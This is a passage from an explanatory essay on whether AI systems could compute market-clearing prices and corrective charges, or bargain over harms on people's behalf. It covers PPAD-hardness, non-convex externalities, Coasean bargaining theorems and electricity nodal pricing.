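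Finding market prices is PPAD-hard even in simple economies. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) reports that the first such result was for people like Scarf's baker, who want goods in fixed proportions. In *Settling the Complexity of Arrow-Debreu Equilibria in Markets with Additively Separable Utilities* (2009), Chen, Dai and colleagues then proved it for people who value each good separately. Such a person might value each of the first two loaves at $5 and any further loaves at $1.

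A price setter could tolerate small shortages, so it matters whether approximate prices are easier to compute. In *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets*, Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2026) studied markets in which buyers with fixed budgets and similarly simple preferences compete for a fixed supply of goods. They proved that finding prices that bring demand for every good to within 9% of supply is PPAD-complete. A later paper raised the threshold to 11%.

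The proof builds a market that works like a computer circuit, in which a high price stands for 1 and a low price for 0. For example, suppose a buyer buys coffee first and spends any leftover money on tea. If coffee is expensive, little money is left and tea stays cheap, but if coffee is cheap, the leftover money pushes up the price of tea. The two prices therefore work like the input and output of a NOT gate. A large enough market of such buyers can represent any problem in PPAD, and its market-clearing prices encode the solution.

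Several kinds of market are easy, including those in which:

- each unit of a good is worth as much to a buyer as the one before
- goods are gross substitutes
- buyers value each good separately, and either the number of goods or the number of buyers stays small.

Letting sellers charge each buyer a different price may also help. *Non-Separable, Quasiconcave Utilities are Easy* (2010) finds that the problem becomes easy for much more general preferences in a model that allows this. Collecting the data needed to tailor prices that closely would raise the privacy problems Parson warned about.

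### Did the AI results of 2026 change this?

AI systems settled many open questions in complexity theory in autumn 2026. Some of their results bear on prices.

One result strengthens the case that prices are hard to compute. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the problem further, so that buyers need only get close to the best bundle they can afford. It proves that the relaxed problem is still PPAD-hard if the "PCP-for-PPAD" conjecture is true. The conjecture is, roughly, that satisfying nearly all of the conditions in such a problem is as hard as satisfying all of them. OpenAI has since proved the conjecture in a manuscript dated September 25, 2026, which *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) cites. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026)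 mentions the proof but still lists the conjecture as an assumption.

Another result made some hard problems slightly easier. Many estimates of difficulty relied on the exponential-time hypothesis, the claim that the time needed to solve a standard logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, describes OpenAI's proof that the hypothesis is false. But the new algorithm is still far from polynomial-time, so it doesn't make PPAD problems easy.

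Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists a new method for multiplying two n × n tables of numbers in roughly n²·²⁵ steps, compared with n³ for the schoolbook method. In theory, the same speedup applies to solving the large systems of linear equations used in linear planning. In practice, such methods have usually been too cumbersome to use, and solvers already save more work by skipping zeros.

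The same post says that none of OpenAI's October results brings P versus NP closer to being settled. If P equalled NP, every problem in PPAD would have a fast algorithm. In November 2026, *Sharp Complexity Thresholds for Network Cournot Competition* (2026) still treated the existence of such algorithms as an open question. The paper studies firms that compete in several connected markets, and finds that the outcome is easy to approximate when each market has few enough firms but PPAD-hard above a certain number.

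### What does hardness imply?

PPAD-hardness means that no algorithm is fast on every possible market, unless PPAD problems turn out to be easy. The proofs use markets designed to behave like circuits, and real markets may be much easier to solve. Linear programming shows how large the gap between worst cases and practical ones can be. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which the simplex method, its standard algorithm, takes exponentially many steps, yet the method has solved industrial problems quickly for decades.

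Nobody has shown that prices are easy to compute for real economies, though. The best-understood easy cases leave out goods that people use together, such as cars and petrol. An AI that tried to set every price might find good ones quickly most of the time but struggle after a large shock, with no way to know in advance how long the search would take.

The difficulty of computing the right prices is not a reason to prefer markets. As the computer scientist Kamal Jain put it, "If your laptop cannot find it, neither can the market." Traders also have to find prices by some series of steps, and if those steps reliably led to the right prices in a reasonable time, a computer could copy them. *Non-Separable, Quasiconcave Utilities are Easy* calls the hardness results a serious blow to attempts to justify the "invisible hand" with algorithms.

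Real markets can work without clearing exactly. Shops hold stock, customers wait, and people trade at prices that later turn out to be wrong. An AI price setter could allow the same slack. The difficulty of computing exact market-clearing prices is therefore a reason to doubt that an AI could keep every market in perfect balance, but it doesn't show that the AI would do worse than the markets it replaced.

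An AI that only adds corrections to market prices can leave the market to balance supply and demand, but it still has to make its own charges consistent with one another. The right toll on one road depends on the tolls on nearby roads, so the AI has to find a set of tolls that each equal the marginal harm once drivers have responded to all of them. This is also a fixed-point problem, though usually a much smaller one.

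Communication is a limit as well as computing power. Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal studied how many messages people would have to send in *The Communication Requirements of Efficient Allocations and Supporting Prices* (2006). Suppose two airlines want airport slots. A take-off slot may be worthless without a landing slot at the other end, so each airline values combinations of slots. Three slots form 7 combinations, and 30 form more than a billion. Nisan and Segal proved that any procedure that always finds the best division must also discover a price for every combination. Even guaranteeing a better result than selling all the slots together to the highest bidder can take a number of messages that grows exponentially with the number of slots.

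A faster computer doesn't help, because the limit is on how much information the airlines must provide. A market faces the same limit. This doesn't contradict the theorem that competitive prices need the fewest messages, because that theorem assumes a convex economy, and this one isn't convex because slots can't be usefully divided. An AI could ask fewer questions if it could predict most of the airlines' values from their routes and timetables, but it could then no longer guarantee the best division of slots.

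### Is the calculation problem undecidable?

Some Austrian economists hope to show that perfect planning is impossible even with unlimited time. In *A Formalization of Austrian Economics*, Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues (2026) translated Mises's basic ideas about purposeful action into formal logic. They used a computer to check that the axioms are consistent and that several of Mises's conclusions follow from them.

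They also state that a version of the calculation problem is undecidable. In their version, a planner has a description of an economy and a target, and must determine whether any feasible allocation meets the target. They claim that no single procedure can do this correctly for every economy their theory allows, because some economies can imitate any computer program. A procedure that worked for every economy could then determine whether any given program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

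The paper only sketches this argument. The full proof needs a theory of production that Komendarczyk and colleagues leave to future work, and their computer checks don't cover it. They don't present the argument as a replacement for Mises's or Hayek's, and they say it would rule out only algorithms running on physical devices, not an all-knowing planner.

Even a complete proof would have little practical importance, because a planner has to deal with only one economy, not every possible one. Similarly, programmers routinely prove that particular programs will stop, even though no method can do this for every program. If the plans cover a fixed number of years and the list of options is finite, a computer could in principle check every plan, though perhaps very slowly.

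### When the marginal price points the wrong way

Even if a price setter can find the right marginal charge, it may lead to the wrong outcome. In separate 1972 papers, David Starrett and the team of William Baumol and David Bradford showed that harmful externalities can themselves make an economy non-convex.

Suppose a laundry beside a factory is worth $100 a day. Each unit of smoke costs the laundry $10, so it closes at 10 units. The factory gains $8 from each unit of smoke, up to 20 units.

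| Units of smoke | Value of the laundry | Factory's gain | Total | Harm from one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $0 | $100 | $10 |
| 5 | $50 | $40 | $90 | $10 |
| 10 | $0 | $80 | $80 | $0 |
| 20 | $0 | $160 | $160 | $0 |

A Pigouvian tax of $10 a unit matches the harm, and the factory emits nothing because it would gain only $8 a unit. The total is $100. With 20 units of smoke, the laundry closes, but the total rises to $160.

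Small experiments would not reveal the mistake. If the price setter allowed one more unit of smoke, the total would fall by $2, so the tax would seem correct. The total doesn't get back above $100 until smoke passes 12.5 units.

Both outcomes pass the usual test for a Pigouvian tax. With no smoke, the harm from one more unit of smoke is $10, and a $10 tax keeps smoke at zero. With 20 units, the laundry has left, so one more unit harms nobody. The correct tax is then zero, and at zero tax the factory emits 20 units.

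The mistake can also go the other way. Suppose the factory gains from only 12 units of smoke, or $96 in total, so having the laundry would be better by $4. If the factory was there first, the laundry never opens. The price setter then measures no harm and charges nothing, and the $4 loss never appears in its data.

The cause is that a victim can lose only so much. Once the laundry has closed or moved away, more smoke does it no further harm. Starrett showed that this can even stop a market for the harm from working. Suppose the laundry sells permits to pollute. At any price above zero, it could close and make unlimited money by selling unlimited permits, while the factory wants only 20. At a price of zero, it would sell none. So no price balances supply and demand.

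Capping the number of permits at 20 solves this. At any price between $5 and $8, the laundry earns more by selling all 20 permits and closing than by staying open, and the factory still makes a profit. The right price exists in that case only because somebody chose a suitable cap.

#### What would an AI need to know?

An AI could avoid the trap by comparing the outcomes directly. It would add up what the laundry and the factory are worth with no smoke, do the same with 20 units, and choose the higher total.

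To do this, the AI needs total values, which are harder to learn than marginal ones. A market shows what customers will pay for one more clean shirt, but not how much they would lose if the last laundry in town closed. Sensors and small experiments also reveal only the effects of small changes from the present situation. Language models already make errors in valuing slightly cleaner water, and their errors could be larger for the loss of a whole river. An AI could learn from places where laundries have already closed, but those places may differ in other ways.

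Once the AI knows the totals, it can still use charges. For example, it can charge $10 for each of the first 10 units and nothing after that. The factory can then pay $100 to emit 20 units, gain $160 and come out $60 ahead, so it makes the right choice. Kaplow and Shavell proposed this kind of schedule.

It works less well with many polluters. Suppose 20 small workshops would each emit one unit of smoke and gain $8. If emissions start at zero, each workshop faces a $10 charge and stays shut, although all 20 could compensate the laundry by paying $5 each and still gain $3 each. No workshop can raise emissions from zero to 20 units alone. The price setter would have to offer all 20 a price of $5 on condition that they all accept, which looks more like organising a deal than posting a price.

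### Actions that interact

The harm an action does often depends on what other people do. Suppose two factories release different chemicals into a river. Either chemical is harmless alone, but together they do $100 of damage. Each factory would gain $60 by operating.

| Factories operating | Gain to the factories | Damage | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| One | $60 | $0 | $60 |
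| Both | $120 | $100 | $20 |

The best outcome is for one factory to operate. But if neither is operating, the marginal harm from each is zero, and a charge of zero would lead both to start. If both are operating, the marginal harm from each is $100, and a charge of $100 would make both stop. Splitting the damage into charges of $50 would let both continue. No single charge for both factories solves the problem, because both would operate at any charge below $60 and stop at any charge above it.

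The price setter could charge one factory nothing and the other $100. Each charge would then equal the harm that factory would do, given what the other was doing. But the price setter would first have to choose which factory should operate, and would struggle to explain to the other why it faces a $100 charge for a chemical that is harmless on its own.

The number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of actions. Thirty yes-or-no actions have 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, combinations, and each could have a different total value. A computer with a way to value each combination could check them all in seconds or minutes. At a billion combinations a second, checking every combination of 60 actions would take about 37 years, so software for problems that large has to use shortcuts. Electricity markets already use such software to search for good combinations of power stations to switch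 on.

The bigger problem is knowing what each combination is worth, because nobody can observe a billion different versions of a town. If the price setter gives each action one price, it has only 30 numbers to represent a billion possible totals. One price per action works well if the effects roughly add up, as with nitrogen from different farms when the river is far from any threshold, but it fails for the two chemicals, whose effects don't add up.

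An AI could do better by also measuring how actions interact in pairs. Thirty actions form 435 pairs, so it would need 465 numbers, one for each action and one for each pair. Including groups of three would add 4,060. Across a whole economy, it could ignore most groups, because a driver in one city hardly ever affects a farmer in another.

Leaving out interactions is still an approximation, and it is most dangerous where no one has seen the combination before, as when a new chemical reaches a river that already contains an old one. If the price setter's records showed that each chemical was harmless alone, it would charge nothing for either, even if the two were harmful together.

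## Could AI agents bargain over harms instead?

Two factories' chemicals are harmless apart but do $100 of damage together. No single charge works for them, but a bargain can, without anyone having to compute a social price. Suppose a fishery bears the damage while both factories run. It can offer one of them $80 to stop. That factory gives up $60 by stopping and the fishery avoids $100 of damage, so each gains $20, and the other factory keeps running.

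The main alternative to a central price setter is to let people make deals like this over harms in general, with AI agents negotiating for them.

### Coase's argument

The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he pointed out that preventing harm to one party harms the other. A rancher's stray cattle damage a farmer's crops, but keeping them off the farmer's land harms the rancher, so we have to ask which harm is greater.

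In Coase's example, the first steer destroys $1 of crops a year, the second another $2, the third another $3 and the fourth another $4. Suppose each steer earns the rancher $2.50. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, a third steer isn't worth keeping, because it would earn $2.50 and cost $3. If the rancher doesn't have to pay, the farmer can offer $2.75 to have the third steer removed, and the rancher will accept. The farmer can pay to have the fourth removed too. The herd ends up at two steers whether or not the rancher is liable for the damage, so the law affects only who pays.

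This works only if rights are clear and transaction costs (the costs of finding partners, negotiating, checking and enforcing agreements) are zero. Coase used that world as a benchmark and thought real transaction costs often prevent such deals. Farrell (1987), in *Information and the Coase Theorem*, reports that some economists see the result as the mere tautology that efficient negotiation leads to an efficient outcome. The result matters only if efficient negotiation is likely.

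### A truck, a street and a fee

Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks AI could make it likely. In the essay on bargaining published by Cosmos Institute, Krier proposes that everyone have an agent that learns their preferences and negotiates for them. One example is a diesel delivery truck. With some invented numbers, it would go like this:

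1. A family has a child with asthma, so its agent asks $2 from any diesel truck that enters the street. Agents for nine neighbours ask 20 cents each, which brings the total to $3.80.
2. The truck's agent sees the total while planning the route. Driving round would cost $5 in fuel and time.
3. The agent accepts and puts $3.80 into escrow, an account that neither side controls.
4. When the truck has driven through, the account pays the households. If the company finds a way not to pay, its reputation suffers and the households can go to court.

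If the detour cost only $3, the truck would take it. If a neighbour in labour needed a clear road to the hospital, the agents would drop their fees to zero or even pay her.

When agents bargain, the households receive the money, whereas a Pigouvian tax goes to the treasury. And nobody has to estimate how much a typical family minds diesel fumes.

Krier still wants a state, though a leaner one. It would define and enforce property rights, run the courts and prohibit actions that should not be allowed at any price, such as releasing a pathogen. Elected governments would decide who starts with which rights. Some questions about a neighbourhood's character would go to a vote that counts everyone equally, however much they could pay.

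### Which costs would agents lower?

In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to make it much cheaper to learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that people keep to them. An agent can run many negotiations at once and start them months earlier than a person would. It can also infer preferences its owner never stated, for example by noticing that a house-hunter keeps choosing homes near parks.

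This is easier for some decisions than for others. Someone selling a house mostly cares about the price and how fast it sells, while a buyer may care about dozens of things. Noise is more like the buyer's case, because how much it bothers people depends on the hour, the kind of noise and who is asleep.

Easier bargaining also creates problems. When AI lets people write tailored job applications with almost no effort, employers receive too many to read. An agent could just as easily demand compensation for every barking dog, and complaining would take too little effort to show that a complaint was serious. One household could pose as ten and collect ten fees from the truck. Agents also create externalities of their own by loading websites with traffic. The network company Cloudflare now lets site owners charge them for it, which Shahidi and colleagues describe as Pigouvian logic.

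Easy communication between agents may not lead to open bargaining either. *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, Rothschild's comment on the chapter, warns that large platforms can protect their market power by restricting which agents may communicate inside their systems. Rothschild also reasonably argues that we should compare agents with the people they replace, not with a perfect negotiator, but adds that mistakes matter more when an agent can commit its owner to a deal than when it only gives advice. The truck example depends on agents making such commitments, for sums so small that nobody would check them.

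Agents should help most with costs that people must pay before they can negotiate. Suppose each side must spend $3 preparing for a deal worth $10. A side that expects only $2 of the $10 won't prepare, so there is no deal. *Transaction Costs and the Robustness of the Coase Theorem* (2001) shows that bargaining over who pays these costs doesn't solve the problem, because that negotiation has preparation costs too. If agents cut the $3 to a few cents, the problem mostly disappears.

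### Bluffing

Easier negotiation doesn't remove the reason to bluff. Suppose a café wants to hold one late concert, and a neighbour has the right to stop it. The concert's value to the café is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and so is the harm to the neighbour. Each knows only their own figure. The concert should go ahead whenever the café's figure is higher.

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee this if either side may refuse to take part and nobody else puts in money. This holds even if the two sides can exchange a million offers instantly and at no cost. With these figures, even the best procedure produces a deal only when the café's value exceeds the neighbour's harm by at least $25.

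A simple procedure does as well as possible. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the café's is higher, the café pays the neighbour the average of the two. In equilibrium, the neighbour asks for $25 plus two-thirds of the true harm, while the café offers $8.33 plus two-thirds of the true value.

| Harm to neighbour | Value to café | Neighbour asks | Café offers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
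| $40 | $70 | $51.67 | $55.00 | Concert, for $53.33 |
| $40 | $60 | $51.67 | $48.33 | No concert, and a $20 gain lost |

About 44% of the concerts that should happen don't, but these are the least valuable ones, so the two sides still get 84% of the possible gains on average. An outsider could achieve full efficiency by subsidizing the two sides, as with Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, but the subsidy would have to be at least $16.67 per dispute. The two sides would gain only that much on average from an efficient decision.

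The theorem doesn't apply if everyone knows that the concert is worth at least $60 and the harm is never more than $50, because both sides will always accept a price of $55. Many everyday disputes may be like this. The theorem also assumes that people's wealth and attitudes to risk don't affect how they value the deal. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) shows that efficient trade can be possible when they do.

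### Would an official do better?

Farrell compared bargaining with a "bumbling bureaucrat", an official who means well but doesn't know what the parties know. In the café example, such an official could charge the café $50, the average harm, and let it decide. An AI price setter might do a little better. If it could tell only whether the harm was above or below $50, it would charge $75 or $25.

| Method | Average gain per dispute | Share of possible gain |
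|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | $16.67 | 100% |
| AI charges $25 or $75 | $15.63 | 94% |
| Best possible bargaining | $14.06 | 84% |
| Official always charges $50 | $12.50 | 75% |

Bargaining does better than the uninformed official, but the AI needs only one crude fact about the neighbour to do better than any bargaining procedure. I think this is the most important point in favour of computed prices, because the AI can improve its estimates, while the theorem's limit on bargaining is fixed.

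The comparison assumes that the AI's estimates are right on average. If the AI always charged $20 by mistake, it would achieve only 48% of the possible gain. The neighbour also loses the right to refuse and may get no compensation.

A posted price can preserve that right. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, studied a single price that either side may refuse. When the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value, such a price can achieve at least half of the possible gains from trade.

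### What happens with many neighbours?

Krier expects some people to hold out for absurd sums. The proposed remedy is a voluntary bargaining club. If a developer wants to build in a neighbourhood, each homeowner privately enters the least they would accept, and software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Because everyone gets the same price, Krier argues, exaggerating can block the deal but can't increase anyone's payment.

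That is roughly true if the developer can do without any one homeowner, but not if everyone has to agree. Suppose ten homeowners would accept sums from $1,000 to $10,000, and the developer would pay each of them up to $15,000. The common price must be at least $10,000, so the homeowner with the highest minimum sets it for everyone. If that person claims a minimum of $14,000, the deal still goes through and all ten get $4,000 more.

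Krier would also charge people a percentage of the price they claim. At 2% a year, the extra $4,000 would cost that homeowner $80. But with even a one-in-ten chance of a sale that year, the exaggeration would be worth $400 on average. A higher fee would discourage exaggeration, but would also penalise people who really value their homes that much.

The problem is much worse in large groups. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied decisions that need everyone's agreement, where people's values are private and independent of one another. They proved that, under mild conditions, the chance that a group agrees to an efficient proposal falls to zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everyone knows the proposal is efficient.

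Suppose 10,000 people live near a factory whose owner wants to run it at night. The owner would gain $750,000, or $75 per resident. The harm to each resident would be between $0 and $100, with an average of $50, for a total of about $500,000. But one person's claim hardly affects whether the deal happens, so residents have good reason to claim nearly $100 each. The claims add up to almost $1 million, and the factory stays closed at night.

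Krier imagines 10,000 residents' agents forming a coalition in a nanosecond and announcing a single price. The agents might manage this, but they would need a rule for choosing the price. If members can veto the price, the same problem returns. If the coalition can overrule its members, they have lost the right to refuse, and the coalition has become something like a small government.

#### Staying out of the deal

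People can also gain by not joining the negotiation. In the earlier example, 20 workshops would each gain $8 from emitting smoke beside a laundry worth $100. If they all pay the laundry $5 to close, each gains $3. But once it has closed, a workshop that paid nothing can emit smoke too and gain the full $8.

Thirteen workshops are enough to make the deal worthwhile, because together they gain $104. Each pays $7.69 and keeps 31 cents, while the seven that stay out each keep the full $8. If joining the negotiation costs even 50 cents, no group of 13 will form. A larger group won't last either, because each member would rather leave and let the others pay. So the laundry stays open, and the workshops miss out on a combined gain of $60.

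Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, analysed this kind of problem and argued that bargaining is truly voluntary only if people first choose whether to take part. The results in their model range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but very small transaction costs are enough to upset the efficient result. They concluded that restoring it requires a form of coercion. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, found that bargaining can fail even when there are no transaction costs and a group can exclude people who don't pay, because some people do better by staying out and negotiating access later.

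### Could agents be more trustworthy than people?

Some of the theorems' assumptions about people may not hold for software, such as the assumption that nobody can check what a deal is worth to somebody else. Two agents could let a neutral program examine their data and report only whether a deal is possible. Shahidi and colleagues suggest something similar for sensitive questions, where both sides commit their agents in advance to ask everything the law allows and disclose only the relevant answers.

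This should work well for the truck, because a program can calculate the cost of a detour from a map and fuel prices. It can also check a medical record of asthma. It can't easily check how much a parent worries, and people could give their agents false information. Checks would also pressure people to share private data. Neighbours who suffer a lot would want to prove it, so anyone who refused to share theirs would seem to suffer very little.

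Commitment helps in a different way. The laundry could run an agent whose published code accepts a deal only if all 20 workshops pay $5 each. Each workshop would then know that staying out would prevent the deal. But a workshop could try to commit first, using an agent coded to pay nothing.

Agents can get round Myerson and Satterthwaite's result if they make binding promises early enough. Binding promises alone aren't enough, because the result already assumes that both sides keep to the rules they agreed. Myerson and Satterthwaite cite earlier work by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, who designed a mechanism that reaches efficient outcomes without a subsidy, but some people expect to lose by taking part once they know their own values. If all the agents on a street signed up for years of future disputes before anyone knew what those would be, everyone might expect to gain overall. The arrangement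 would be easier to sustain if agents couldn't quit after a bad month. It would still be hard to attract people who already know that they are unusually sensitive to noise, or unusually noisy.

### Payments without negotiation

Two recent papers keep Coase's idea of payments between the parties but drop the negotiation. In *The Quiet Hand of Regulation* (Andrei and Garlappi, 2025), nobody reports anything. Each participant receives:

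payment = (own action − average action) × price

A participant who does less than the average pays. The price depends on an outcome that everyone can observe at the end. Suppose farms along a river prevent an average of 10 kilograms of run-off each. The price is $30 a kilogram if the river ends the season in its normal state, and $60 if it is worse. A farm that prevents 14 kilograms, 4 more than the average, receives $120 in a normal season and $240 in a bad one. A farm that prevents only 6 pays the same amounts. The payments always add up to zero, so they cost the treasury nothing.

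A farmer who sees that her soil is already waterlogged will expect a bad season and a high price, so she will prevent more run-off without having to tell anyone what she knows. Andrei and Garlappi prove that the outcome is the best possible when people act only on their own information, and better than under a tax fixed in advance. They also apply the rule to an AI arms race in which firms overinvest to take customers from one another. Firms that invest more than average would pay those that invest less.

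The proof assumes a very large number of tiny participants and a regulator who can observe every action. The price must also equal the social value of one more unit of the action. So although the regulator doesn't need the farmers' private information, it still has to know what a healthy river is worth, as in Montero's auction.

In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, a principal pays a learning agent whose actions affect the principal. The principal first searches for the smallest payment that makes the agent choose each action. If the agent takes a cleaner route for $50 but not for $25, the principal tries $37.50, and so on. The principal then uses these payments to steer the agent towards the actions that are best for the two of them combined. The average loss per round shrinks towards zero over time.

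In a small simulation, an agent could move fast and pollute, move slowly, or take a detour that reduced pollution. Without payments, it overwhelmingly chose to move fast. A flat subsidy for the detour cut pollution and raised total welfare, but the subsidy was much simpler than the scheme in the theorem.

The theorem covers one principal and one agent, and it requires the agent to respond well to whatever payments it is offered. A shrewder agent would refuse $50 now to get $80 later, much as the Soviet manager held back output to keep next year's target low. According to the paper, without some such assumption about the agent's behaviour, the principal's losses don't fade with time.

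### Who starts with the rights?

In Coase's example, the herd ends at two steers whoever has to pay. That result may fail when one side is poor. Suppose a poor family could pay at most $2 to keep a truck off its street, but would want $15 to let it in. The detour costs $8. If the truck's owner has the right to use the street, the truck drives through, because the family can't offer $8. If the family has the right to clean air, the truck takes the detour. Both outcomes are efficient by the standard of willingness to pay, and bargaining can't determine which is better.

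Krier accepts this and calls the starting rights a constitutional choice. Existing law would be the baseline, and democratic politics would change it where necessary. The choice also affects how people behave. If trucks had the right to use any street, a company could plan trips it didn't need so that residents would pay it to cancel them. AI agents would make such threats easy to organise.

Differences in quality between agents could also matter. Krier compares agents to phones, since a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and suggests public vouchers for people who can't afford an agent. But agents bargain against each other, so even a small advantage could be worth paying for. Shahidi and colleagues note that if performance depends on computing power, the price of an agent could rise with the stakes. A family with a voucher might therefore still have a worse agent than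 the haulage company. Shahidi and colleagues also warn that an agent supplied by a platform may steer its users towards the platform's interests.

### When is bargaining the better choice?

Bargaining looks best when few parties are involved, they can identify one another, and the main uncertainty is how much each minds the harm. A café and its neighbour may settle on one concert a month with the windows shut, an arrangement a price setter probably wouldn't think of. Bargaining also suits the case of the two factories and the fishery.

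Computed charges work better than bargaining for traffic, run-off and carbon dioxide, where each action affects a great many people a little. Some of the people whom carbon dioxide will harm haven't been born, so they can't send agents to bargain. *A theory of (de)centralization* (Klibanoff and Poitevin, 2022) reaches a similar but narrower result for two towns, one of which runs a project that harms the other. A central authority that can't make binding agreements with the towns does better than every form of bargaining the paper considers, but only if the harm is large and what the towns might want varies little. Otherwise, at least one form of bargaining does as well or better. An AI that knew more about each town would presumably do better than bargaining in more cases.

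Taxing a harm and also letting agents bargain over it can make things worse. Take the factory whose night shift is worth 100 and does 90 of harm to its neighbours. With a tax of 90, the factory runs the shift and keeps 10, which is the right outcome. But if the neighbours' agents can also bargain, they could offer the factory 50 to stop the shift. The factory would accept because 50 is more than 10, and the neighbours would gladly pay 50 to avoid 90 of harm. The shift would then stop, even though it is worth more than the harm it does.

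Today the difficulty of organising the neighbours often prevents this. If AI agents removed that difficulty, Pigouvian taxes that now work well could start to overcorrect. One solution is to pay the tax to the neighbours, who would then have no reason to pay the factory to do less harm. But the price setter would have to estimate the harm without relying on the neighbours' reports, because they would have a reason to exaggerate it.

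## What have computed prices achieved so far?

Computers already calculate prices for electricity, some roads and warehouse space. In the electricity and road systems, people lose real money when a price is wrong and can gain by gaming it. Researchers have also built simulated economies in which an AI learns to set taxes, but the AI is usually given facts that a real price setter would have to discover.

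### Electricity prices by place and minute

PJM runs the largest wholesale electricity market in the United States, covering all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. Power stations send it offers to sell, and companies that supply customers send bids to buy. As Streetwise Professor describes, the operators of such markets feed these offers and bids into an optimisation program, which works out which stations should run. They update the schedule as conditions change. Prices vary by place and can change every five minutes.

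Besides bids, the operator needs to know the layout and electrical characteristics of its own transmission lines, and it must forecast total demand, according to Berkeley Lab's *Overview of Types of Relevant Knowledge*. Power stations have to report what they can do, when they plan to shut down and any other limits.

Electricity prices differ between places because the power lines between them can reach capacity. Suppose three identical lines connect a valley, a hill and a city in a triangle. The city needs 300 megawatts. Stations in the valley offer power at $20 per megawatt-hour and stations on the hill at $40, and both can supply plenty. Electricity spreads over every path, so two-thirds of the power sent from one corner to another takes the direct line, and one-third goes through the third corner. The line from the valley to the city can carry only 150 megawatts.

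If the valley supplied everything, 200 megawatts would flow along that line. The cheapest plan within the limit is 150 megawatts from each place. To give the city one more megawatt without overloading the line, the hill must produce 2 more and the valley 1 less. That costs 2 × $40 − $20 = $60 an hour, so power in the city costs $60, although no station's asking price was above $40.

The software can get the same answer from the line's shadow price. One more megawatt of capacity would let the valley replace 3 megawatts from the hill, saving $60. The price at each place is then:

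price = $20 + $60 × share of power sent there from the valley that uses the full line

| Place | Share using the full line | Price per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Valley | 0 | $20 |
| Hill | 1/3 | $40 |
| City | 2/3 | $60 |

The extra $40 in the city is a social price, like the toll on the crowded road. A customer who uses more power takes up room on the line and forces others to rely on more expensive stations. Two people trading power privately would have little reason to consider those other customers, and might not know which lines their trade affected.

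As *Time to Double Down on Uniform Pricing in U.S. Energy Markets* explains, every accepted seller at a given location receives the same price, set by the last unit accepted. A valley station that offers power at $15 still gets $20 when that is the price there. A small station therefore has little reason to overstate its costs, since its offer rarely changes the price and it might lose the sale by asking for more.

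City customers in the example pay $18,000 an hour, but the stations receive only $9,000 because the rest is the charge for congestion. In PJM, congestion cost $3.17 billion in 2025. Financial rights are supposed to return this money to customers, but MyChesCo's *PJM Market Report Finds Energy Markets Competitive, Capacity Markets Not* says customers got back only 59.4% of what they paid during part of the current planning period.

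Most European countries instead have a single national wholesale price, which policymakers defend as fair. When the resulting schedule would overload a line, the grid operator pays to change the schedule. *The Cost of Fairness in Electricity Markets* (Linnenbrink, 2026) shows how producers can exploit this. Suppose a producer behind a full line sells power at the national price of $40 per megawatt-hour, knowing that the operator will have to cut its output. If it can buy back its obligation for $20 per megawatt-hour, it keeps the other $20 without producing anything, and these profits go to the producers that help the network least.

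### Why prices aren't enough

When power stations have start-up costs, there may be no market-clearing price. Suppose a town needs 150 megawatt-hours for one hour. Station A can supply 100 at $30 each. Station B can supply another 100 at $40 each, but it costs $1,000 to start. At any price below $50, B would lose money however much it sold, so only A offers power. Above $50, B wants to sell all 100, so the two stations together offer 200. There is no price at which the two stations offer exactly 150.

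The operator works around this by ordering B to produce 50 megawatt-hours and setting the price at $40 per megawatt-hour, the cost of producing one more. B earns $2,000 but spends $3,000, so the operator pays it an extra $1,000, known as uplift.

A decentralised market has trouble with the same costs. *Avoidable Costs and Market Design* (Goeree, Lindsay and Del Pozo, 2026) compared ways of trading in an experiment. In ordinary trading, a seller who pays to start up can't be sure of finding enough buyers to cover the cost. Markets in which traders could submit a schedule, with different terms for different quantities, were much more efficient and protected sellers better from losses. They worked best when traders could keep revising their schedules.

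But side payments also give stations a reason to lie. If B claims that starting up costs $1,500, it receives $1,500, as long as it remains the cheapest option. *Optimal Uniform Pricing for Multi-Interval Dispatch without Make-Whole Uplifts* (Norambuena-Guzman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that even a station too small to affect the price can gain by inflating its offer.

Side payments also arise because stations need time to raise or lower their output. The software has to plan ahead using forecasts that may be wrong, so the price can end up below an offer the software has already accepted. In California in 2022, such payments came to about $141 million, or 21% of the cost of energy in the real-time market. Norambuena-Guzman and colleagues propose a pricing rule that needs no side payments. In their tests, it removed the reason to inflate offers, but customers paid more.

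PJM's side payments are smaller relative to its size. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) reports that they totaled $764.8 million, about 1% of everything PJM billed in 2025. More than half was for January, and one generating unit received 15% of the year's total.

### Policing the bids

A full line can also let a local supplier raise prices. In the triangle, the valley can't send the city any more power, so the hill has to supply 150 megawatts. If one company owned all the hill's stations, it could offer power at $100 instead of $40 and still sell the same amount. The city's price would rise from $60 to 2 × $100 − $20 = $180.

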